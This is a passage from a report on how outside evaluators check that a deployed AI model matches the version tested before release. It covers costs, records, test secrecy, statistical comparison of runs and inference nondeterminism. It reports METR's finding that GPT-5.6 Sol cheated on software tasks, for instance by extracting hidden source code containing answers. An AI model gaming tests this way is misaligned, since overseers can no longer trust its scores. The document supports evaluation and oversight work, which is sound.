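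Repeating short questions is cheap. Suppose an evaluator asks GPT-6 Astra 200 questions 20 times each, with 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per answer. At OpenAI's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the 4,000 answers would cost $420, or $210 as a batch job. The lowest customer tier allows a million tokens a minute, so the rate limit would let the run finish in about ten minutes.

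Long tasks cost far more, because each step sends the earlier work back to the model as input. If each of 100 tasks takes 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, one attempt at all of them costs about $3,000 before any discount for repeated input. Twenty attempts cost about $60,000. An outside group may be able to afford this once but not every month, so frequent checks will mostly use short questions.

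Checks also have to end when the provider retires the snapshot. Some hosts commit in advance to a minimum period of availability. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page lists the model's launch date as 16 April 2026 and the earliest date its service on Bedrock can end as 16 April 2027.

### A second set of tests

An outsider can't reproduce a dangerous-capability score from a safeguards-off version on the public API, so an evaluator needs two sets of tests before release. The first measures the dangerous capability on the safeguards-off version. The second contains tests that will still work on the public API, and the evaluator runs it at the same time on the release candidate, the version the developer intends to launch. After the launch, the evaluator repeats the second set on the public endpoint.

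Matching results are evidence that the public model is the release candidate. The dangerous-capability score also applies to the public model only if the release candidate and the safeguards-off version have the same underlying abilities. The evaluator can test this by running the harmless part of the second set on the safeguards-off version too. If the two versions perform very differently on ordinary programming, the developer changed more than the safeguards.

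Developers sometimes offer evaluators only a near-final checkpoint, as OpenAI did with o1. A later mismatch might then reflect only the last weeks of planned training. The evaluator should ask for brief access to the finished version, since the second set takes much less time to run than a full evaluation.

The second set should measure abilities close to the dangerous one without setting off classifiers. The tasks could include finding ordinary bugs in code for hacking, and answering university-level questions about cells and proteins for biology. Anthropic warns that its classifiers can also block harmless work in both fields, so it makes sense to try the questions first on a public model with classifiers and drop any that are blocked. The set should also include a fixed group of harmful requests so the evaluator can compare refusals.

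### What to record before release

Access to the release candidate ends, and anything the evaluator failed to record is then lost. A useful record includes:

- every prompt in full, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and any files
- the model identifier in the request and the one in the response
- reasoning effort, token limit, streaming, fallback and all other settings, including defaults
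- the exact version of the harness
- the complete text of many answers to each prompt, with their lengths and stop reasons
- the time of each request, and the account and region that sent it
- the scorer, meaning the program or instructions that turn answers into marks

Omitting a small detail, such as the maximum answer length, can ruin a comparison. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only that limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, because almost every answer stopped before reaching a result. It scored 51.55% at 256 tokens and 93.18% at 1,024. An evaluator who compared runs with different limits could easily conclude that the provider had replaced the model.

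This mistake is easier to make when reasoning is on, because reasoning tokens usually count towards the limit. When Verma switched on Qwen's reasoning and kept the limit at 256 tokens, the model used all of them for reasoning and scored 8.4%. He recommends reporting the limit, the actual output lengths, the share of answers that hit the limit and the conditions that make the software stop an answer.

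The scorer can matter just as much. Verma used three different rules to extract the final number from each answer in a fixed set, and the score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule. These figures come from one small model and one kind of problem, so they don't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But they are a good reason to keep the answers, so that the evaluator can later mark the old and new ones with the same scorer.

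Many answers per prompt are necessary because a single answer is weak evidence of how often the model gives it. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, one stored success could also have come from a model that solves it every time.

METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of its tasks can also influence how often a model cheats. An evaluator who tidies the instructions between two runs may therefore change the behaviour being measured.

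The record of an evaluation should include the account used, because the same request can have different effects from different accounts. Anthropic applies a set of restrictions called preserved thinking to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2, but on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 it applies them only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2, a conversation contains blocks of the model's reasoning that work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If another evaluator replays a stored conversation from an unrelated account, the API removes these blocks and the model still answers, but without its earlier reasoning. Running each conversation again from the first message avoids this problem.

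Evaluators also need permission to keep and publish their records. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says it can freely publish the parts that depended only on information that is now public. A stored answer from an unreleased model may not qualify, so the testing agreement should cover later comparisons with the public model.

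### Who sees the test items

Evaluators have good reasons to keep their tests secret. If the questions end up in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model was trained on the answers. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous themselves. But the provider can see every question sent through its API.

Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store their requests, but that outsiders may have no way to verify it. This promise is usually unavailable for Fable 5.2, because Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, with exceptions only by express permission. A provider can keep data without training on it, but the evaluator has to trust the provider not to.

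The makers of ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, created a "semi-private" set in response to this problem. They don't publish it, but they accept that running it on commercial APIs may leak it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested on the semi-private puzzles and not the fully private ones.

Nobody but the evaluator can repeat a test whose questions are private. If the evaluator reports that a public model no longer matches the tested one, readers have to trust the evaluator, just as they previously had to trust the provider. Bucknall and colleagues discuss two further objections to secrecy. The public may want to scrutinise the quality of an evaluation, and developers can help evaluators do better work if they know the methods. After an early audit of one of its models by the team that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors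 more if it had known more about their approach.

Re-running tests makes the conflict worse, and evaluators can't fully avoid this. To compare answers to the same question, an evaluator needs a reference sample from before the release. The provider usually hosted the model then too, which means it has already seen any question that has a reference sample. Evaluators can partly solve this by using templates to generate new problems of the same type and difficulty for each run, for example by changing the numbers and names. They can then compare overall scores, but not answers word for word.

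A sensible compromise is to divide the tests into three parts. The evaluator publishes the first so that anyone can repeat the check. It keeps the second private and publishes only its content hash, so that it can later prove that it didn't change the questions. It generates fresh problems from templates for the third. Abraham and Bucknall similarly suggest rotating tests or giving qualified outsiders access to non-public ones, because a provider could otherwise tune its model to a known set while its behaviour changes elsewhere. They expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it.

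### Terms of service and safe harbours

An evaluator may lack permission to run the tests. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may deter outside evaluation. Of these, only Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to build competing products, a restriction that a company's lawyers could stretch to cover benchmarking. Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 have neither restriction. Among the hosting services, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

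The six restrictions differ in how much they hinder outside evaluators. A university group that measures refusal rates is not building a competing model, so a clause about competing products is much less of an obstacle to it than Cohere's ban. Still, companies do enforce such clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under one of them, and press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That dispute was between direct competitors, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent auditor, but an auditor who depends on a customer account may not want to risk losing it.

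Abraham and Bucknall don't report why companies have these terms, but some likely reasons are legitimate. A competitor can train its own model on the answers of another company's model (distillation), and running a large test set many times can look much like an attempt to do this. Anthropic says it applied its restrictions on reasoning blocks to new accounts first because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. Companies may also want to prevent rivals from publishing unfair comparisons, or to avoid embarrassing results.

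Abraham and Bucknall propose a regulatory safe harbour to protect independent benchmarking done in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Evaluators might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law contain comparable protections.

These conditions would need careful wording. A ban on commercial purposes could exclude auditing firms that charge for their work, and full disclosure of methods could expose private questions. If evaluators had to give notice before a test, the provider could treat their requests differently, so notice afterwards would be safer. The safe harbour would also need to protect the evaluator's account, because the provider could still cut off access even if it couldn't sue.

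## How are the scores of two runs compared?

Suppose an evaluator gives a release candidate 1,000 questions in June and gives the public endpoint the same questions in August. The candidate answers 80% correctly and the endpoint 77%. The model may have changed, or the three points may be chance. The evaluator can find out by following these steps:

1. Fix the harness, items, settings and scorer, and use the same ones in both runs.
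2. Choose the smallest difference that would matter, before seeing the second score.
3. Calculate how many items it takes to detect that difference.
4. Run both versions, and label the items so that the two results for each one stay linked.
5. Compare the results item by item.
6. Report the difference with an interval around it.

When METR (2026) revised its time-horizon test in January, it changed some of the tasks and moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect. Its estimates for models it had already measured shifted somewhat. A difference between an old estimate and a new one would therefore reflect the changes to the test as well as any change in the model.

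The scorer has to stay the same too, because the rule for extracting answers can change a score greatly, as Verma found. Scores from a fixed scorer can still be misleading. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API. On a test of following instructions, Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under the strict official rule, but only 0.04 points below under a looser rule that allows variations in surface formatting. If formatting can affect the marks, both runs are worth scoring under a strict rule and a looser one.

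The smallest difference that matters depends on the finding. Both versions of Sol scored so far below OpenAI's threshold in the protein-binding test that a three-point shift would not change the conclusion. But if a model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, a three-point fall to 96% means it complies four times as often.

### Treating the runs as separate samples

A score's standard error measures how far the score typically is from the value it would have with unlimited questions of the same kind. For questions marked right or wrong, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 80% correct on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so here it is about 77.5% to 82.5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes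 the standard method for language models and recommends publishing the standard error next to every score.

An unpaired comparison treats the two runs as independent samples. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 1.8 points in our example. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.6 points to a rise of 0.6. Since the interval includes zero, the evaluator can't rule out that nothing has changed.

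To see how many questions would have been enough, we can use Miller's sample-size formula:

items needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ difference²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The variance for an unpaired comparison is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.337. Multiplying this variance by 7.84, the square of 1.96 + 0.84, and dividing by 0.03² gives about 2,940 questions in each run.

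### Pairing the results

The unpaired comparison ignores that both versions answered the same questions. Most questions are easy for both versions or hard for both, and only the questions on which the versions differ are evidence of a change. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question. The table shows two possible outcomes for 1,000 questions.

| Result on a question | Scores of 80% and 77% | Scores of 80% and 80% |
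|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 735 | 750 |
| Right in June, wrong in August | 65 | 50 |
| Wrong in June, right in August | 35 | 50 |
| Wrong both times | 165 | 150 |

In both columns, 100 questions changed result. In the first, 65 of them went from right to wrong and 35 went from wrong to right. McNemar's test (1947) measures how unlikely such a split would be if the model's accuracy hadn't changed. Each question that changed result would then be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A hundred tosses split 65 to 35 or more unevenly only about 0.35% of the time, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the accuracy fell. The paired standard error is about 1.0 point, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 1 to 5 points. When we treated the runs as separate, we couldn't tell clearly from the same scores whether the accuracy had changed.

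*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of this test that detects only falls in accuracy, which suits its aim of checking whether a cheaper way of serving a model has damaged it. An evaluator worried about dangerous abilities also needs to detect rises, which requires the two-sided version above.

The formula for sample size stays the same, but the variance is now roughly the share of questions whose result changes between runs. If that share is 10%, detecting a three-point fall takes about 870 paired questions, less than a third of the unpaired number. Miller gets 969 questions in a similar example by taking the variance to be 1/9, but his stated assumptions give 1/12, which would lower the number to about 730. His advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is sensible either way.

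Assuming that 10% of questions change result is reasonable for two very similar versions of a model, but optimistic for models that are less alike. Kübler and colleagues measured this share on about 25,000 questions with Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Repeating the run changed the result on 1.3% of questions. Changing the serving software or hardware raised this to 2.4% to 2.8%, and versions with lower numerical precision differed from the original on 4% to 13%. These runs used temperature 0, and sampling at a higher temperature adds further changes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. For a model with 80% accuracy that is 0.16, and the evaluator would need about 1,400 questions.

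Some questions are more useful than others for detecting a change in the model. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with a little randomness added, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Dropping those questions would have cut the test nearly in half while keeping 86% of the changes caused by one low-precision version and 89% of those caused by another. Xu and Wu found that several popular benchmarks are now too easy or too hard to be very informative about OpenAI's recent models. On GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, at most 27% of the questions they tried had a success rate between 10% and 90% for any of the three models they tested.

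An evaluator who trims a test this way should still keep some of the questions that the tested model always got right. A closely related model will probably get them right too, but an unrelated one might not.

Pairing is only possible if the records link the two results for each question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when reasoning fails and a model needs tools, kept the result for each of its 5,000 problems but did not link the results across conditions, so it had to compare the averages of three runs. Linking the results would have allowed a paired test without further calls to the model.

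### Related questions and repeated answers

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests break this assumption when they ask several questions about one passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Statisticians call such a group of questions a cluster, and a clustered standard error accounts for the tendency of answers within a cluster to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that the ordinary standard error was 0.44 and the clustered one 1.34. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

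Clustering matters for the new problems an evaluator might generate to keep test items secret. Ten problems from one template, with different names and numbers, are a cluster, and so are ten answers to one question. If an evaluator asks 100 questions ten times each and treats the results as 1,000 independent items, the confidence interval will usually be too narrow.

Averaging several answers to each question is still useful because it reduces what Wang calls prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. It does not reduce data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. According to Wang, on HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, two models with about 50% accuracy have to differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison is significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between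 2 and 4.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and may only replace variation between repeated answers with variation between questions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting one true-or-false question right and a 40% chance on another. At temperature 0, it will get the first right every time and the second wrong every time. Its answers to each question no longer vary, but its average scores on the two questions are further apart.

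Data noise matters less when an evaluator only wants to know whether the model has changed than when they are comparing two models' general skill. An unchanged model should have the same success rate on any given question in both runs, so a reliable difference on the chosen questions is evidence of a change, even if they don't represent any wider set. To conclude that the model has become worse at mathematics in general, the evaluator also has to allow for data noise.

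### Showing that two scores agree

A non-significant difference doesn't establish that the deployed model matches the tested one, because the test may have had too little power. For example, with 200 paired questions, if 10% change result between runs, the test would miss a real three-point fall in the score about 73% of the time.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons from public records between a compressed model, such as one stored at lower precision, and its original. In 1,207 of them, the data could show neither a significant difference nor agreement within two points. The paper also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had a preset numerical limit on the acceptable difference.

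In an equivalence test, the evaluator tries to reject the opposite null hypothesis, that the two versions differ by at least some margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of three points, one test has to rule out a fall of three points or more, and the other a rise of three points or more. If each test uses a 5% significance level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3.

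In the right-hand column of the table above, both versions scored 80% and 100 questions changed result. The 90% interval for the difference in scores runs from −1.6 to +1.6 points, so the evaluator can report agreement within three points, or within two if that margin was chosen beforehand.

Since both tests have to succeed, the sample size has to allow for either one failing. When the true difference is zero, 80% power leaves a 10% chance of failure on each side, and the multiplier becomes (1.645 + 1.28)², or about 8.56. With 10% of questions changing result and a margin of three points, this gives about 950 paired questions. The number grows in proportion to the share of questions that change result:

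| Share of questions that change result | Questions to detect a 3-point difference | Questions to show agreement within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 440 | 480 |
| 10% | 870 | 950 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 1,900 |

Singh publishes similar numbers for popular benchmarks, but they are too low. His formula uses 0.84, which allows for only one of the two tests failing, where it should use 1.28. For the 10% case it gives 687 questions, but with that many the chance of showing agreement is about 60%, not the 80% he states. Multiplying his numbers by about 1.4 corrects this.

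The right-hand column of the table also assumes that the true difference is exactly zero. If the deployed model is really one point worse, showing that it is within three points takes about 1,550 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

The margin has to be set before the data are collected. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of what happens when the model that grades answers is replaced, instead calculates margins from its own results and calls them exclusion bounds. These bounds show how large an effect the data rule out, but not that smaller effects are harmless. One of the study's comparisons had only 33 items and could not rule out a fairly large effect, so the study recommends treating it as inconclusive.

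A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared each model's accuracy in the two languages on 900 paired puzzles. The difference was significant for four models under McNemar's test, but it was at most 4.8 points, and all four passed an equivalence test with a margin of ten points. Both results are correct, but whether it is useful to call the scores equivalent depends on whether ten points was a sensible margin. If an evaluator reports the confidence interval for the difference, readers can apply their own margin.

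### Equal scores from different answers

Passing an equivalence test on accuracy doesn't show that two models are the same. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, the two models each correctly answered 34 questions that the other got wrong.

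Kübler and colleagues compared two low-precision versions of Llama-3.1 8B with the original. Each version changed the result on about 9% of questions. For one version, the gains and losses cancelled out. For the other, accuracy fell by 0.79 points, which was highly statistically significant on a test of that size. So the evaluator should report how many questions changed result as well as the net difference.

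However, some of those questions would also have changed result if the evaluator had run the same model twice. To account for this, Xu and Wu asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. To check the method, they shuffled the answers between the two models 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. The analysis flagged no questions in at least 95% of the shuffles.

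Every comparison showed real improvements on some questions and real declines on others. Sol scored 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5 on a set of 100 hard mathematics problems. It was reliably worse on 15 of the problems but reliably better on 9. On 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, Sol scored 1.4 points higher but was reliably worse on 4.4% of them.

Comparing success rates question by question is useful for checking a model's identity, because a replacement could easily land within a point or two of the original's total but is much less likely to match its success rate on every question. The method is affordable for short questions. At the prices used earlier for GPT-6 Astra, 50 answers to each of 100 questions would cost about $525. Comparing only one answer per question is less reliable. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open-weight models in which this missed 42% of the questions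 that had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

One weakness of Xu and Wu's study is that they finished collecting answers from each model before starting on the next. If OpenAI altered its serving software during those two weeks, some of the differences they attribute to the models could have come from that change. An evaluator who compares a release candidate with a later public model can't avoid this problem, because the two runs happen at different times.

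Scores for separate subjects can reveal changes that a total hides. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of two families of open-weight models. Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 3 in three subjects but got worse at physics, and Qwen 3 improved on Qwen 2.5 in three but got worse at law. But every extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator tests 20 subjects separately at the 5% level, an unchanged model will fail at least one test about 64% of the time. Kübler and colleagues suggest comparing the largest fall in any subject with simulations of how large the largest fall would be by chance. Pooling all the subjects works better when a change affects all of them slightly.

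### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model works through many steps, using tools and reading the results, so small random differences have more chances to grow. Each attempt also costs more, so evaluators tend to run fewer.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, in which an agent tries to repair 500 real software faults and automated tests check the repairs. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the lowest and highest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across these combinations. For example, Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 scored between 19.8% and 25.2% in the same harness.

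Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the point at which the runs diverged but did not make them steadier. Numerical differences in the serving software were enough to make them diverge. In one case, two attempts at the same repair by Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first attempt looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

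An agent's success on a given task can therefore depend largely on luck. DeepSWE-preview, another of the models, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If an evaluator made one attempt at each task in June and another in August, many results would change even if the model hadn't.

The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference with 80% power takes about 9 full runs of each version, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. By the same formula, detecting our three-point fall would take 4. Nine runs of 500 tasks are 4,500 attempts, which would cost $135,000 for each version at $30 per attempt, the figure from the earlier example of long tasks on GPT-6 Astra. The study covers only open-weight models,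 and newer commercial models may vary less, so an evaluator should measure the variation in the tested model before deciding how many runs to do.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 would be even harder to repeat. OpenAI gave METR access to the special versions described earlier, a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

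METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
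|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement, partly because it has too few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more. After METR discarded the attempts with cheating, it had no data on several of the informative long tasks.

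Suppose somebody repeats the test on the public endpoint with the standard method and gets an equally wide interval. If the errors of the two estimates are independent and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the estimates would have to differ by a factor of about 4.4 for the difference to be statistically significant. If the model's true time horizon had doubled, from 11.3 to about 23 hours, the comparison would detect the change only about 15% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the time horizon would have to change by a factor of about eight.

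Comparing the two versions task by task should be more precise than this, because some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which would be the same in both runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the organisation's analysis code and raw data, so an outsider can at least use the same calculation. But comparing task by task doesn't add more long tasks or resolve how to count cheating.

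A change in cheating could also look like a change in ability. If a later version of Sol had the same skills but stopped cheating, it might honestly solve some of the tasks that METR had marked as failures, which would raise its time horizon under the standard method. The evaluator should therefore record each attempt as solved, failed or cheated, and compare the share of each outcome between the versions.

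Even a precise repeat would not fully test METR's conclusion that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because METR also relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Asking the public Sol several hundred short questions would be a better way to check whether it is the model METR tested, provided that METR or OpenAI had kept the tested model's answers to them.

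## How much do answers vary when nothing has changed?

Before blaming the provider for a difference between two runs, an evaluator needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. At ordinary temperatures, most of the variation comes from sampling. Rounding also causes small differences in the probabilities themselves, which is called numerical nondeterminism. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness of sampling but not these differences.

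### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

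Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Each token's probability depends on many long sums, and rounding can change a sum's result when the numbers are added in a different order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The serving software splits up a sum differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy. Batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests, so the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. Another common explanation is that a GPU's parallel parts finish at unpredictable times, but the paper shows that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result.

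These differences rarely matter when one token is clearly the most likely, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compared two answers to one question at the point where they diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature 0, the two runs continued with different words. Every later token depends on the text before it, so the rest of the answers could differ too.

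Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

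Two of these answers picked at random would match at most about 8% of the time, so an evaluator who treated any difference in the text as a change of model would raise a false alarm at least 92% of the time on this prompt. An evaluator who compared only the first 100 tokens would have raised no false alarms.

Providers can prevent this kind of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the usual calculations with versions whose order of addition doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These versions were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 answers in a separate test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program. But customers can't turn on such a mode themselves, and answers may still change when the provider moves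 to different hardware or software.

### The effect of hardware and serving software

Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, or about three of the test's 30 competition problems. On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the standard deviation to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on the larger test. Small errors have more chances to reverse a near-tie between possible next tokens when the reasoning is long, so a few hard problems that require long answers are a poor way to check a model's identity.

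Serving software can change the text of many answers without changing many scores. Verma found that repeating a run with the same software changed the text of 0.86% of answers to mathematics problems. Switching between two programs that compute attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, changed the text of 39% to 55% of answers across three models.

He also tested prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same text. Turning it on changed between 34% and 47% of answers but moved average accuracy by less than one point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right. An evaluator would probably have noticed the caching by comparing exact wording, but not by comparing total scores.

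Differences between serving programs can be much larger when their default settings differ. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights at temperature 0 in five such programs and a reference implementation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on school mathematics in the reference implementation and 61.9% in Ollama. The researchers traced much of the gap to Ollama's settings, which added an extra token at the start of the prompt and applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.35 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.67 points in a separate test.

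Switching the serving program also changed how easily users could get around the same model's safeguards, by up to 8.9 points on a standard test. Pape and colleagues ran models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on their own hardware, so these figures don't measure how much a large commercial API varies. A company serving its own model is also less likely to choose unsuitable defaults by accident.

### Deciding which changes count

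Ollama's repetition penalty affects every answer in the same direction, so it is not random noise. Lower numerical precision or a new default system prompt can also shift answers consistently. A provider may have good reasons for such changes, such as reducing costs or preventing misuse, but an earlier evaluation may no longer describe the public service. *Ventor-QTest* distinguishes honest engineering differences from undisclosed low precision and substitution, but acknowledges that an outsider can't tell from the text alone which of these caused a deviation.

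The evaluator has to choose which differences count as a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the strict null hypothesis that the model's parameters are exactly the same. By that standard, a tiny update counts as a change even if it affects no answers, but adding a system prompt that makes the model refuse twice as often does not.

A broader null hypothesis allows for several acceptable configurations, such as different types of GPU. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks a provider's calculations by repeating them with the same random seed. It sets the alarm threshold using a pool of acceptable configurations and reports a problem only when a result falls outside the pool's normal range. A wider pool makes small changes harder to detect. With two GPU types in the pool, the method had difficulty detecting a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on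 one Qwen model. It performed much better when the provider and the verifier used the same hardware.

Evaluators should write down this choice before they see the public model's results. Otherwise they could call a difference routine maintenance or a broken promise depending on which conclusion they prefer. For a safety finding, a sensible rule would be to ignore changes in wording and count any change that moves the tested behaviour by more than a stated margin, whatever its cause.

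### Calibrating the alarm

Calibration means measuring how much the check's results vary while the model stays the same, and using that spread to set the alarm threshold. An evaluator could do it as follows:

1. Run the check many times on the release candidate, at different hours and on different days.
2. Calculate the average score and the standard deviation between runs.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate and set the threshold from the spread.
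4. Repeat the check several times on the public endpoint just after release, to see whether its results vary more.

Suppose 40 runs over two weeks average 81%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, flagging any new score more than about 3 points from the average will flag about 5% of runs even when the model hasn't changed. A threshold with a much lower false-alarm rate is harder to set, because 40 runs contain little information about scores that should occur once in a thousand runs.

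Forty runs in one afternoon might all reflect the same server load, so they would be less useful than forty runs spread over days or weeks. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed GPT-4o snapshot the same physics task ten times every three hours for nearly three months. The average score was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no long-term drift. However, repeating patterns, which the researchers interpret as daily and weekly rhythms, accounted for about 20% of the variation over time. Together, these patterns produced a difference of up to 0.139 between the highest and lowest expected scores.

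The researchers suspect that providers save computing power at busy times in ways that reduce quality, but they couldn't observe OpenAI's servers. Their evidence comes from one task and one model. An average of ten answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 from sampling alone, so the pattern would be hard to see in any single measurement. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a different task over five days, including a weekend, and found fairly stable averages. It is unclear how common these rhythms are, but spreading the calibration runs over a week costs nothing extra.

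Runs made just after release can reveal extra noise on the public servers, but they should not replace the reference sample. If the provider had already substituted another model, the evaluator would calibrate the alarm to accept it. Ideally, the provider would keep the release candidate available for a few days after launch. The evaluator could then send the same questions to both versions at the same hours, so a busy period would be more likely to affect both.

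The reference can also vary. *Ventor-QTest* treats its reference probabilities as fixed, so its confidence intervals leave out any drift in the reference and could be too narrow. An evaluator can reduce this problem by collecting the reference sample on several days and including day-to-day differences in the spread.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used a much stricter threshold to monitor 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. It reported a change only when its measure of difference was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's running average. The minimum filtered out small shifts, and the comparison with each endpoint's own history prevented false alarms on unusually noisy endpoints. If every endpoint was available throughout, the monitoring involved more than half a million checks, and a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced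 over 25,000 false alarms.

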